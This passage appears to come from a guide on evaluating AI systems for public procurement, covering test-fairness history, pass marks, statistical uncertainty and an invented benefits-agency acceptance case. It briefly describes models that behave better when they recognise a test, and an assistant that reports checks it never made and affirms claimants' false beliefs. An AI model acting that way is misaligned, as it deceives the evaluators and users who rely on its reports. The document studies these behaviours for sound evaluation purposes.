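Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that such conflicts follow from algebra. He restated the rival definitions as four rules about the correlation between group membership and test score. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) sets out these rules, which use only two other correlations, those of group membership and test score with success. In the invented example, these are 0.30 and 0.60 respectively.

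| Rule | Permitted correlation between group and score | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | Group with success, divided by score with success | 0.50 |
| Thorndike's | Same as group with success | 0.30 |
| Darlington's third | Group with success, multiplied by score with success | 0.18 |
| Darlington's fourth | None | 0 |

The actual correlation between group and score is 0.50, so the product passes Cleary's rule exactly and fails the rest. Darlington's third rule requires group membership to be unrelated to the score once we know who would succeed, which is close to Cole's idea. His fourth allows no correlation between group and score, even if the groups differ in how many would succeed.

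Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or if success is unrelated to group, and neither is common. Fairness rules also differ in how far apart the groups' scores should be when a test predicts poorly. If the score correlated with success at 0.40, Cleary's rule would require a correlation of 0.75 between group and score, while Darlington's third would allow 0.12. Under Cleary's rule, a less accurate product can therefore separate the groups more and still count as fair. This gives buyers good reason to ask how accurate the scores are before accepting a seller's statement that they "mean the same thing" for every group.

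All of these rules except the fourth assume that the measure of success is sound. Thorndike objected that earlier work had assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased outcome. If supervisors underrate people from Group 2, a product that predicts their ratings will pass Cleary's check by repeating the mistake. Later, larger studies also found that the college entrance test overpredicted Black students' grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the test may have been biased, but less so than the grades.

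### Why the debate ended without agreement

Most of the definitions of fairness that machine-learning researchers now use had appeared by 1976. Cole's 1973 rule is identical to "equality of opportunity", which Moritz Hardt and his co-authors introduced to machine learning in 2016. Robert Linn's rule from the same year as Cole's requires equal success rates among those selected, and is now called predictive parity. Researchers in both periods proved that several attractive definitions cannot all hold when base rates differ between groups.

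Work on mathematical definitions of a fair test seems to have stopped soon after a special journal issue in 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the definitions conflicted and nobody had a technical reason to prefer one. Several researchers came to think the choice depended on values, such as how to weigh an individual's predicted performance against widening opportunity. Some wanted to state those values openly and maximise expected benefit. In 2001, Cole wrote that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair, and that the profession's views often differed from the public's.

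Test-makers kept searching for differential item functioning because it required less of them. They could do it with data they already controlled, then remove or rewrite the flagged questions. This improved the tests but didn't settle how anyone should use the scores. Stewart and colleagues later applied the same method to HarmBench.

In the old dispute, Cleary and Darlington treated fairness as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn treated it as a property of how someone uses the test. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Cleary worked for Educational Testing Service, a test publisher that could not know in advance who would take its tests or how many places a college would have. An AI developer is in the same position. It can report whether its scores are equally accurate for different groups, but the agency buying the system sets the cut-off and the number of places. The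 agency itself therefore has to choose among the columns of the hiring table, and it should do so before it sees which column suits its preferred product.

### What civil-rights groups asked of NIST

Many AI products do not select anyone. A chatbot that recommends houses can still direct buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods, an illegal practice called steering. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations of language models on this case. On March 31, 2026, it and 17 other organisations sent NIST their requests in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

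The groups mainly wanted changes to the part of the guidance on deciding what to measure. For high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment, they asked for evaluations to cover both disparate treatment, where a system gives different outputs for identical inputs depending on the person's group, and disparate impact. Testers would have to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences and report results separately for each protected group. The groups also asked NIST to support new benchmarks for particular fields, because existing ones were not designed to find steering or similar discrimination. BBQ scores track general reasoning, so a good score would be weak evidence about where a chatbot tells people to live.

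Some requests came from practical problems. Staff who checked the raw housing results by hand found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The groups also worried that a company might withdraw the model used as a judge, which would break the test, so they asked for a plan to replace it.

The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so it is better evidence for checking by hand than for any claim about how often chatbots steer. Ten weeks later, the Justice Department rejected liability based on disparate impact alone, so federal guidance is less likely to require all of this. But measuring a difference is separate from being liable for it, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

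Separate results for each group require more data than most sellers collect. Suppose a product makes errors in 10% of 200 replies to one group and 14% of 200 replies to another. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A four-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance only with about 500 replies per group. Sending the same requests twice, with only a name or neighbourhood changed, usually requires fewer replies because the requests no longer differ in difficulty. But such pairs test for disparate treatment, so they will miss a product that handles some people's requests badly because they write in another dialect or ask about other things.

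### When a test favours one seller

Only part of this reasoning applies to competing products. Cleary's definition applies well. If one developer's products misbehave more in use than rival products with the same score, the test is biased in that developer's favour. This could happen if its models are better at recognising tests and behave better when they do. Thorndike's rule does not apply, because a developer has no claim to a share of contracts in proportion to the number of good models it makes. Griggs has no legal force here, but a buyer can use its reasoning. For example, a minimum score on a general knowledge benchmark may exclude a small company's excellent document summariser for reasons unrelated to the work.

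Sellers are entitled to equal treatment as bidders, though they don't have the civil rights of human test-takers. US law requires a federal agency to evaluate competing proposals on the factors named in the solicitation, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office. An agency that chose a system based on its score would have to defend how it produced that score.

A required answer format can accidentally favour one seller. Suppose two products answer 200 questions, and the scoring program accepts only single-letter answers. Product A gets 160 right, all in the correct form. Product B gets 170 right but writes a sentence instead of a letter in 15 of those cases, so it scores 155 and loses despite giving more correct answers. If the agency's software can accept only single letters, B's formatting errors should count. Otherwise they are construct-irrelevant variance,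 and the officer should report them separately or let every bidder correct its output format on sample questions before the test.

Giving every product the same prompt is not always equal treatment either. In an experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a prompt that greatly changed Claude's answers left GPT-4o's unchanged. An agency that tests all bidders with instructions its staff wrote for the current supplier's model gives that supplier an advantage. The advantage is real and relevant if the agency will keep using those instructions. But if each seller will configure its own product, each should write its own test prompt, with the same information and deadline.

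Refusal policies can also change which product ranks higher. Suppose 20 of 200 factual questions concern elections, and Product A's developer has configured it to decline all of them. Both products state a falsehood in 10% of the answers they attempt. Out of all 200 questions, A makes 18 false statements and B makes 20, so A looks slightly more truthful. If the agency counts correct answers instead, B leads by 180 to 162. An election office needs those 20 answers and should count A's refusals as failures. A patent office could drop the election questions, and the two products would then tie.

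A judge from one bidder's model family is harder to deal with. It may prefer a familiar style, or share a false belief with the product and so mark a wrong answer as right. Sheahan and Carroll had a similar worry about using an OpenAI model to grade other OpenAI models. A buyer might try to cancel the effect by using a judge from each side, with results like these invented ones:

| | Product A | Product B |
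|---|---|---|
| Judge from A's developer | 88% | 82% |
| Judge from B's developer | 83% | 87% |

Each judge scores its own developer's product higher. The averages, 85.5% for A and 84.5% for B, suggest a near tie only if both judges favor their own developer's product equally. The same scores would result if A's judge were neutral and B's judge marked everything five points lower, then added ten points to its own developer's product. In that case, A would be six points better. We can't tell from the four scores which explanation is correct.

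Using a judge from a company that isn't bidding removes the obvious conflict of interest, but the judge may still score one product's style more highly. Its accuracy is therefore still worth measuring for each product, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, by having people grade a sample of replies without knowing which product wrote them. If the judge is too lenient towards one bidder, the officer can correct the scores or discard the judge, provided the solicitation stated that this might happen.

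## Setting a pass mark and counting wrong decisions

After a fair comparison of five products, a contracting officer still has to decide whether to trust the ranking and whether even the best product is good enough to accept. Some of these decisions will be wrong. Psychologists who designed hiring tests worked out how to estimate the number of wrong decisions, which depends on more than the test's validity.

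### What a valid score adds to a choice

In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that give the share of selected applicants who will succeed in a job. The tables require three numbers: the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who would succeed; the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer hires; and the correlation between test score and performance. They assume that scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution.

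*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a statistics package, works through a case in which half the applicants would succeed, the employer takes the top fifth and the correlation is 0.35. About 70% of those selected succeed, compared with 50% under random selection, which is a large gain for such a modest correlation. An agency that picks the best of five offers would succeed slightly less often, about 66% of the time, because the best of five is usually less exceptional than the top fifth of a large field.

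A test is less helpful when good candidates are rare. According to the original tables, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, if only 5% of candidates are satisfactory and the correlation is 0.15, taking the top-scoring 5% raises the success rate from 5% to 9%, so 91% of selections are still mistakes.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser went beyond counting successes in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957). As Roach (1984) explains in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a review for the US Air Force, they showed that a test's value depends on the decision, the strategy for making it, the value of each outcome and the cost of testing. Their formula, which builds on earlier work by Hubert Brogden, is

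gain = N × T × r × SD × z − cost

N is the number selected, T is how long they stay, and r is the correlation between score and performance. SD is the standard deviation of the candidates' yearly value in money, and z is the average standardised score of those selected.

Suppose an agency picks one of five products for two years, and the products' yearly value to the agency has a standard deviation of $200,000. The top scorer of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.3, the expected gain over a random pick is about $139,000 before costs, so a test that costs $60,000 is worth buying. If r is 0.1, the gain is about $46,000, which is less than the test costs.

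Few agencies would pick at random without the test, though. *Continuous and monetary utility* describes Sturman's argument that the realistic baseline is whatever procedure the organisation already uses. If the agency's usual review correlates 0.2 with value, replacing it with a test that correlates 0.3 again adds only $46,000. The money figures are also largely guesswork, and Roach reports that Cronbach and Gleser considered them the weak point of their method.

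### The chance that the higher scorer is better

For a choice between two systems, a simpler formula gives the chance that the one with the higher score also has more of the trait:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation between score and trait, and the arcsine is in radians. In *CL*, a statistics teaching note, Wuensch (2015) credits the formula to Dunlap and tabulates its results.

| Correlation between score and trait | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
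|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) explain in *Common language effect size for correlations* that the formula gives the chance that, of two cases picked at random, the one higher on one measure is also higher on the other. Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at about 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. The invented honesty test had a reliability of 0.90 but correlated with honesty at only 0.45, so the higher scorer of two systems would be the more honest one about 65% of the time.

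The formula assumes that score and trait follow a joint bell curve, and that the two systems are a random pair from the population used to measure r. Products on a shortlist are usually more alike than that population, so the correlation among them will usually be lower. The formula also does not account for the size of the lead. If r is 0.6, the higher scorer has a 54% chance of being better when it leads by a fifth of a standard deviation, and an 86% chance when it leads by two.

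A buyer rarely knows r for a disposition. Sheahan and Carroll found an average rank correlation of 0.57 between WildChat and actual use, which would correspond to a chance of roughly 70%, but their result came from only five models by one developer.

### When most of the rejected systems are good

Accepting or rejecting systems one at a time raises a different problem. Suppose a test fails 80% of systems that have a bad disposition and 10% of those that do not. The table shows the results for a pool of 100 systems and a pool of 1,000, each with 20 bad systems.

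| | 20 bad in 100 | 20 bad in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad systems rejected | 16 | 16 |
| Good systems rejected | 8 | 98 |
| Bad systems accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Good systems accepted | 72 | 882 |
| Share of rejected systems that are good | 33% | 86% |
| Share of accepted systems that are bad | 5% | 0.5% |

In both pools, testing cuts the share of bad systems to about a quarter of what it was. The test is equally accurate in both, but a failed system is probably bad in the first pool and probably good in the second. To tell whether a failed system is probably bad, an officer needs the base rate as well as the 80% and the 10%, and nobody has measured the base rate for most dispositions.

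Government agencies have faced this problem when screening people for honesty. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed lie-detector tests, particularly for staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Its example has 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supports. With a threshold sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. A threshold that fails fewer people would reduce the false alarms to 39 but let eight spies pass. This second threshold would classify more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

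The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not to action against the employee. Most of the evidence for the polygraph came from questions about specific incidents, such as a mock crime, and the council did not think this evidence carried over to general questions about past disloyalty. It accepted that screening might deter spies or prompt confessions because people believe in the test, but warned that the same belief could lead agencies to relax other safeguards.

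An employee either is or isn't a spy, but many AI models occasionally misstate a tool result. The base rate of "bad" systems therefore depends on how much misbehaviour the buyer will tolerate, and could be high.

A buyer can also retest the systems it rejects. If the agency gives the 114 rejected systems a second test with the same error rates, and rejects only those that fail both, it rejects about 13 bad systems and 10 good ones. It then rejects about 88 fewer good systems, but the number of bad ones it accepts rises from four to about seven. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is unlikely if they share a format or a judge. The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining tests this way, but found no serious studies of it for security screening.

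### Setting the pass mark

The Department of Energy requires minimum performance thresholds in its solicitations but leaves each buying team to set them. Exam boards have long had to choose such thresholds. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, describe several methods and insist that none finds a "true" pass mark, because all depend on judgement.

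The best-known method is named after William Angoff. A panel, ideally of 10 to 15 experts, first agrees on what a borderline candidate can do. Each expert then estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. Experts whose estimates differ widely explain their reasons, and everyone may revise their estimates. Each expert's estimates are added up to give a pass mark, and the panel averages these marks.

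For a 200-question honesty test, the panel of experts would imagine an assistant that is only just acceptable. Suppose they expect it to answer acceptably on 95% of 120 plain factual questions, 80% of 60 ambiguous ones and 60% of 20 in which a user pushes it to say something false. That makes 114 + 48 + 12 = 174 acceptable answers, a pass mark of 87%, so the product that scored 84% would fail. An assistant exactly on the borderline would pass about half the time.

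The method works less well for AI than for schoolchildren. Teachers have met many borderline pupils, but few people have much experience of barely acceptable AI assistants. Experts may also misjudge which questions are hard for a model. NIST's *New Report* (2026) covers a test of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Zieky and Perie recommend showing the experts real results after their first estimates. This would help with AI too, though it may pull the pass mark towards what current products can achieve.

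An agency can give the same test to its present system, or to the staff who do the work now, instead of imagining a borderline assistant. If staff answer 81% of the questions acceptably, a product at 84% may be an improvement even though the panel would reject it. The Swedish breast-screening trial used this kind of standard, comparing AI with existing practice. The standard is low if the present system is poor, and the comparison can mislead if the product's mistakes are harder to notice than those of the staff.

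Whichever method produces the first figure, the agency should adjust it for the harm each kind of mistake does. Zieky and Perie point out that for an airline pilot's licence, passing someone unfit is clearly worse than failing someone competent. Suppose raising the pass mark in the earlier example makes the test fail 95% of bad systems but also 30% of good ones. In the pool of 100, the agency would accept one bad system instead of four and reject 24 good ones instead of eight. The higher mark is better if accepting a bad system does more than 16/3, or about five, times as much harm as rejecting a good one. In the pool of 1,000, the higher mark prevents the same three bad acceptances but rejects 196 more good systems, so accepting a bad system would have to do more than about 65 times as much harm. Two agencies that use the same test and weigh the mistakes the same way may therefore need different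 pass marks if the proportion of bad systems in their pools differs.

A buyer with several tests must also decide whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Zieky and Perie note that a total over all the tests is usually more reliable, whereas separate pass marks make failure depend on the least reliable test. Separate marks also exclude more candidates than buyers may expect. In one example from the guide to the Taylor-Russell method, half of the candidates pass each of two tests, but only 30% pass both. An agency may still need a separate mark for a failure it cannot tolerate, because good factual accuracy should not make up for leaking personal records.

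### When a two-point lead is a tie

Small differences between scores often mean less than they seem to. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because they depend on which questions happened to be chosen, as well as on variation in the model's answers. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

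Suppose an agency asks two products the same 200 questions ten times each, and Product A scores 86% and Product B scores 84%. If the variance of repeated answers to one question averages 0.05 for each product, the standard error of the difference on these questions is √(0.05/2,000 + 0.05/2,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.6 to 3.4 points, so A is better on this benchmark.

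But the agency's staff will ask other questions. Suppose the gap between the products varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points, because each is better at different things. This adds 0.25²/200 to the variance and raises the standard error to 1.9 points. A's lead could then be anything from −1.7 to 5.7 points, so the test can't show which product is better on questions of this kind. Running the same questions more times would barely help, as with Gray Swan's scenarios. If the lead stayed at two points, separating the products would take about 700 different questions, each asked ten times.

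Keller and colleagues recommend a type of statistical model, closely related to item response theory, that gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy in many cases but requires more assumptions. It can also show where the uncertainty comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. They answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their success varied more between table questions. A tester would therefore gain relatively more from adding new table questions and from repeating the argument questions.

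### Why the winner's score is too high

The top scorer among many candidates is usually good, but luck has usually raised its score too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions. The effect is like that of publishing only the best of many results, but here the buyer selects the best result, so it also affects honestly reported scores on private questions.

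Suppose five products would each answer 84% of all possible honesty questions acceptably, and each takes a separate 200-question test. The highest of the five scores will average about 87%, which is the panel's pass mark, and the chance that at least one product reaches it is slightly better than even. The agency would then accept a product that is no better than the four it rejected and falls short of the agency's standard. The effect is usually smaller if all the products answer the same questions, because an easy set raises every score.

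To estimate the overstatement on a real leaderboard, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked all the entries again, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full number of tasks. On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two joint leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Thirteen of the 173 entries belonged to a leading group that could not be reliably ranked, including three that were 2.4 points behind. On a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, the correction lowered the top score by 3.9 points.

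The correction only removes luck in the choice of tasks, so a score inflated by leaked questions will stay too high. It can also overcorrect when the real differences between products are about as large as the noise. Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was too high by an average of 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 points after.

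A buyer can use the same idea without the statistics by choosing the winner on one set of questions, then comparing its score on a fresh set with the pass mark. The fresh score is still uncertain, but the winner's earlier luck does not inflate it. Halving the overstatement by enlarging the original test would take about four times as many questions for every bidder, so retesting only the winner usually takes fewer questions overall.

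## Writing an acceptance case and keeping it current

An agency that has set a pass mark and retested the winning product still has to write down why the results justify buying it. This acceptance case is a validity argument for one purchase. An auditor or a losing bidder can use it to check the agency's reasoning, and the agency's staff can use it to see which later changes would invalidate that reasoning.

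Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant on its website to answer claimants' questions about who qualifies, how much they will receive and when to apply. Above all, the assistant must not mislead them. The agency, the product and all figures about them in this section are invented.

The agency counts a reply as misleading if a claimant who acted on it could lose money or miss a deadline because the reply is false, omits a condition that applies to that claimant, or claims a check that the assistant did not make. This definition is broader than honesty as MASK measures it, which excludes sincere mistakes and lies of omission. A sincere mistake can cost a claimant a month's rent just as a lie can. The assistant could avoid misleading anyone by referring every claimant to a human, so the agency also requires it to answer at least 85% of routine questions itself.

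### The argument, link by link

Before testing, the agency writes out Kane's chain of inferences, with the result that would defeat each claim and what it would then do.

| Link | Claim | Evidence sought | What would defeat it | Decision if defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to score | The count of misleading replies is right, and similar questions would give a similar rate | Two benefits officers grade 600 private questions separately | They disagree on more than 10% of replies | Reject the result and test again |
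| Score to trait | A low rate means that the assistant rarely misleads in any of the ways defined | Officers read every failure and compare the questions with the definition | A kind of misleading reply that the test left out turns out to be common | Accept for narrower use, or require a fix |
| Trait to behaviour in use | Claimants who use the assistant are no more often wrong about what to do than those who don't | A randomised pilot | They are wrong more often, by two percentage points or more | Reject |
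| Behaviour to decision | The assistant is good enough for each type of question | Phone staff answer the same questions | It misleads more often than staff on any type | Accept for narrower use, or reject if it fails on routine questions |

The agency draws the 600 questions from last year's enquiries and removes personal details. The officers disagree on 5% of the replies, and a third officer settles those. The officers count 24 misleading replies, or 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 5.5%. The agency accepts the first link.

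In 13 of the 24 failures the assistant leaves out a condition, in eight it states a rule wrongly, and in three it reports a check that never happened. All 24 fit the definition, so the score doesn't include formatting errors or clumsy style. But none of the 600 questions comes from a claimant who already believes something false and wants the assistant to confirm it. The agency therefore writes 60 short conversations of this kind. In one, a claimant says a neighbour told her she needn't report a weekend job. The assistant goes along with the false belief in nine of the 60, which contradicts the broad claim that it rarely misleads. The agency asks the seller to fix this.

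The seller's 84% on an honesty test plays no part in this argument, because the agency has tested the product on its own questions.

The agency addresses the decision link before the pilot because it has no reason to pilot a product for questions on which it would not accept that product.

| Type of question | Misleading replies, assistant | Misleading replies, staff |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as payment dates (300) | 3 (1%) | 6 (2%) |
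| General rules (200) | 7 (3.5%) | 8 (4%) |
| Individual circumstances (100) | 14 (14%) | 5 (5%) |

On routine questions and general rules, chance could explain the assistant's small lead over staff, so the agency concludes only that it does about as well as they do. It does clearly worse on questions about individual circumstances, such as a parent who works part-time and shares custody. The agency accepts the assistant for the first two types and requires it to refer all other questions to staff.

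None of the 500 replies on those two types gave a wrong appeal deadline, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. With 20,000 such enquiries a month, that would be 120 wrong deadlines a month. Few claimants could undo a missed appeal, so the agency has the website insert appeal deadlines from its own records instead of letting the model write them.

The first results came from the product before these changes, so the agency tests the revised version on new questions. The revised version refers 93 of 100 questions about individual circumstances to staff and gives a misleading reply to one of the seven it answers. On 200 other questions, it gives four misleading replies and needlessly refers 12 claimants. It goes along with a false belief in two of 60 new conversations, although the true rate could be as high as 11%. The agency records this last result as the weakest part of the case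 and has its staff watch for such replies in the pilot.

In the British trial of medical chatbots, the models did well alone but badly with users, so the third link has to be tested with real claimants. The agency randomly assigns 800 volunteers to the assistant or to the existing website and phone line, then asks each what they would do next. Officers judge the answers without knowing which group each volunteer was in, and correct any mistakes before the volunteer leaves. Among volunteers with the assistant, 10% are wrong, compared with 13% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.4 percentage points fewer errors with the assistant to 1.4 points more, and that upper end is within the two-point margin. The agency accepts the assistant for the two types of question, but only in English, because it tested no other language.

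The comparison group is expensive but hard to do without. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a trial, run with Colorado's labour department, of a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts of benefits cases. Staff liked the tool, and results were better than historical figures, but it saved no time compared with the control group. Without that group, the department could easily have bought the tool for a benefit it did not deliver.

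### What the published guidance asks for

No published guide covers this whole case. The most useful one for the first two links is the checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not tell whether a lead was due to chance. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and under 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, which buyers may well see on a model card.

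Bean and colleagues recommend that designers

1. define what they are measuring,
2. measure only that,
3. choose representative tasks,
4. acknowledge the limits of reused data,
5. prepare for leaked questions,
6. compare models statistically,
7. analyse errors, and
8. justify the benchmark's validity.

They suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for every skipped item, and an officer could ask a seller for the same document. They applied the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but they want more clarity when anyone reads the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The benefits agency's officers found the same kind of problem when they compared their questions with the definition of misleading. But the checklist is for people who build benchmarks, and it does not tell a buyer how good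 a score has to be.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance (AI 800-2) on choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. The guidance is mainly for technical staff, though NIST expects procurement specialists to benefit too. NIST took comments on it until March 31, 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a second draft (AI 200-2), which was open for comment until October 6. This draft describes how an organisation can build an assessment around its own objectives, so it is closer to what the benefits agency needs. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, similarly says of the draft that passing matters less than whether the organisation learned what it needed to know from the evaluation. Neither draft appears to be final, so an officer who cites one in a solicitation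 should give its date.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance of this kind, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Several items in *Best Practice* repeat Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, so their agreement is not independent support. *Best Practice* adds useful detail on running tests, such as recording the exact model version, the company serving it and every setting. But it excludes red-teaming, the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a benefits agency needs the last two most. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, covers tests of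 a model's propensity to cause harm, including harm the user never intended, but Anthropic sells models that would be subject to such tests.

The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on procurement, addresses the problem through the contract. Its *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* covers version control, notice of changes, incident response and returning to an earlier version. The organization advises buyers to agree on what terms such as "accuracy" mean, but doesn't explain how to check that a test measures the trait it is named after.

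These guides also conflict in places. Bean and colleagues prefer new questions to reused ones, while the network starts from a survey of public benchmarks. The agency needs new questions for benefits enquiries, because no public benchmark covers its rules. The network also suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to find the prompt that brings out a model's abilities. That would leave the agency 120 to 180 of its 600 questions for the final test, and with 150 questions the interval around a 4% rate would run from about 1% to 7%. The network calls its split a rule of thumb, so an agency that will use one fixed prompt can choose that prompt with a few dozen questions and save the rest for the final test.

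Openness and secrecy are harder to reconcile. NIST's draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging good practice, because outsiders can then check the grading. But published questions can leak into training data, and claimants' conversations are confidential. The agency could show an auditor everything and publish only retired questions.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to cover a system's reliability as well as its accuracy. This gap directly affects the benefits case. A reliable system, in the engineering sense used here, performs consistently, copes with changed conditions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and fails without serious harm. The Princeton researchers measured 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.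 They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

The benefits agency asked each question once, so it cannot distinguish an assistant that misleads on the same 24 questions every time from one that has a 4% chance of misleading on any question. Both would average 24 misleading replies in a single run of 600. Over five runs, the first would still mislead on only 24 questions, which the agency could send to staff, but the second would mislead at least once on about 111. The agency could follow the Princeton group's practice of five runs for 100 of its questions by asking them four more times, which would take about 40 hours of grading.

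### When the evidence expires

An acceptance case describes one product, used by certain people for certain tasks. When the product, its users or their tasks change, the agency has to decide which evidence still applies, and the contract should give it the time and access to do so. The periods in this table are suggestions for the example, not legal standards.

| Change | Evidence it weakens | Matching contract term |
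|---|---|---|
| The developer updates or replaces the model | All test results and the pilot | 30 days' notice, access to the new version for testing, and the old version kept available for 90 days |
| The seller edits the prompt, filters or document search | Results on referrals and false beliefs | No edits without approval, and a dated log of each one |
| Benefit rules change | The answer key, and replies about the changed rules | The seller loads new rules before they take effect, and the agency retests those topics |
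| New groups of claimants, languages or benefits | The mix of questions, the comparison with staff and the pilot | A separate test for each new use, with no penalty if the agency decides against it |
| New tools, such as one that submits forms | The definition of the trait, because an assistant that acts can do harm without saying anything false | Tools stay off until the agency has tested them |

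Existing federal terms cover only part of this. GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that makes outputs markedly less truthful. The benefits agency needs notice before every change, because the seller may not know how an update affects replies about housing benefit. The Department of Energy's yearly check also helps, but a developer may replace a model more than once between checks. A reseller can promise notice only if the developer has agreed to notify it first, so the officer should ask to see that agreement.

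A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. The International Network warns that companies sometimes serve a degraded version of a model, for example because they store its numbers at lower precision or have set it up wrongly. The agency can check for this by sending the assistant 200 private questions a month. If the assistant normally misleads on 2% of them, an alarm set to go off at nine or more misleading replies will do so by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate rises to 6%, the alarm will go off in 85% of months, but if it rises to 3%, the alarm will go off in only about 15%.

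This monthly test can detect changes in the product, but not in what claimants ask. To detect those, officers have to grade a random sample of real conversations and compare the result with the rate the agency expected. The contract should therefore give the agency the conversation logs, all complaints, and the total number of conversations, which it needs to calculate an incident rate. The seller should also report serious incidents at other customers who use the same version, with those customers' details removed.

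A buyer first needs the right to test the system. Ho and colleagues describe a law school with experts in AI governance that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The seller dropped the term in last-minute negotiations, so a buyer may lose nothing by asking. Federal agencies are better placed. Ho and colleagues read OMB's April 2025 purchasing memorandum as requiring contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. The memorandum also bans terms that stop an agency from disclosing test results internally. Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that "internally" includes outside evaluators working for the agency. Until OMB does, an agency can write this into its contract. A state benefits office or a private company has to negotiate all of these rights for itself.

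Finally, the agency needs the right to suspend the assistant at once, go back to the previous version, and end the contract without penalty if a new version fails the original test. It should also keep its questions, grades and logs so it can test a replacement. These rights are of little use if the agency has closed its phone line, so the acceptance case should name who will answer claimants while the assistant is off.

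### Who can afford all this

Ho and colleagues argue that evaluation should continue as long as a system is in use, and that American law already provides most of the authority for this. In their three-level scheme, every AI project would report performance measures each year, contractors would monitor quality under their contracts, and agencies would run pilots or randomised trials for the highest-stakes projects. They point out that benchmarks, red-teaming and audits cannot show whether a system causes better results, because none of them has a control group.

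Examples from the US government show that a legal duty is not enough. US Customs reported that a system for flagging travellers and cargo was above target on every measure, but none covered accuracy or false alarms. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Evidence Act of 2018 told agencies to plan evaluations but left out a recommendation to let them set aside money for the work. An agency in that position may well choose measures it is sure to meet.

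The benefits case gives an idea of the time required. Suppose writing and checking a question takes 15 minutes and grading a reply takes three.

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 1,020 questions and conversations | 255 |
| Two officers grading 1,420 replies, including the repeats | 142 |
| Staff answering 600 questions, and two officers grading them | 110 |
| Two officers judging 800 pilot answers | 80 |
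| Total before signing | 587 |

At $60 an hour, plus $20 per volunteer, this costs about $51,000. Having one officer grade 200 test replies and 200 real conversations each month for a year adds about $14,000. The total is around 3% of a $2 million contract, but more than three times the price of a $20,000 one.
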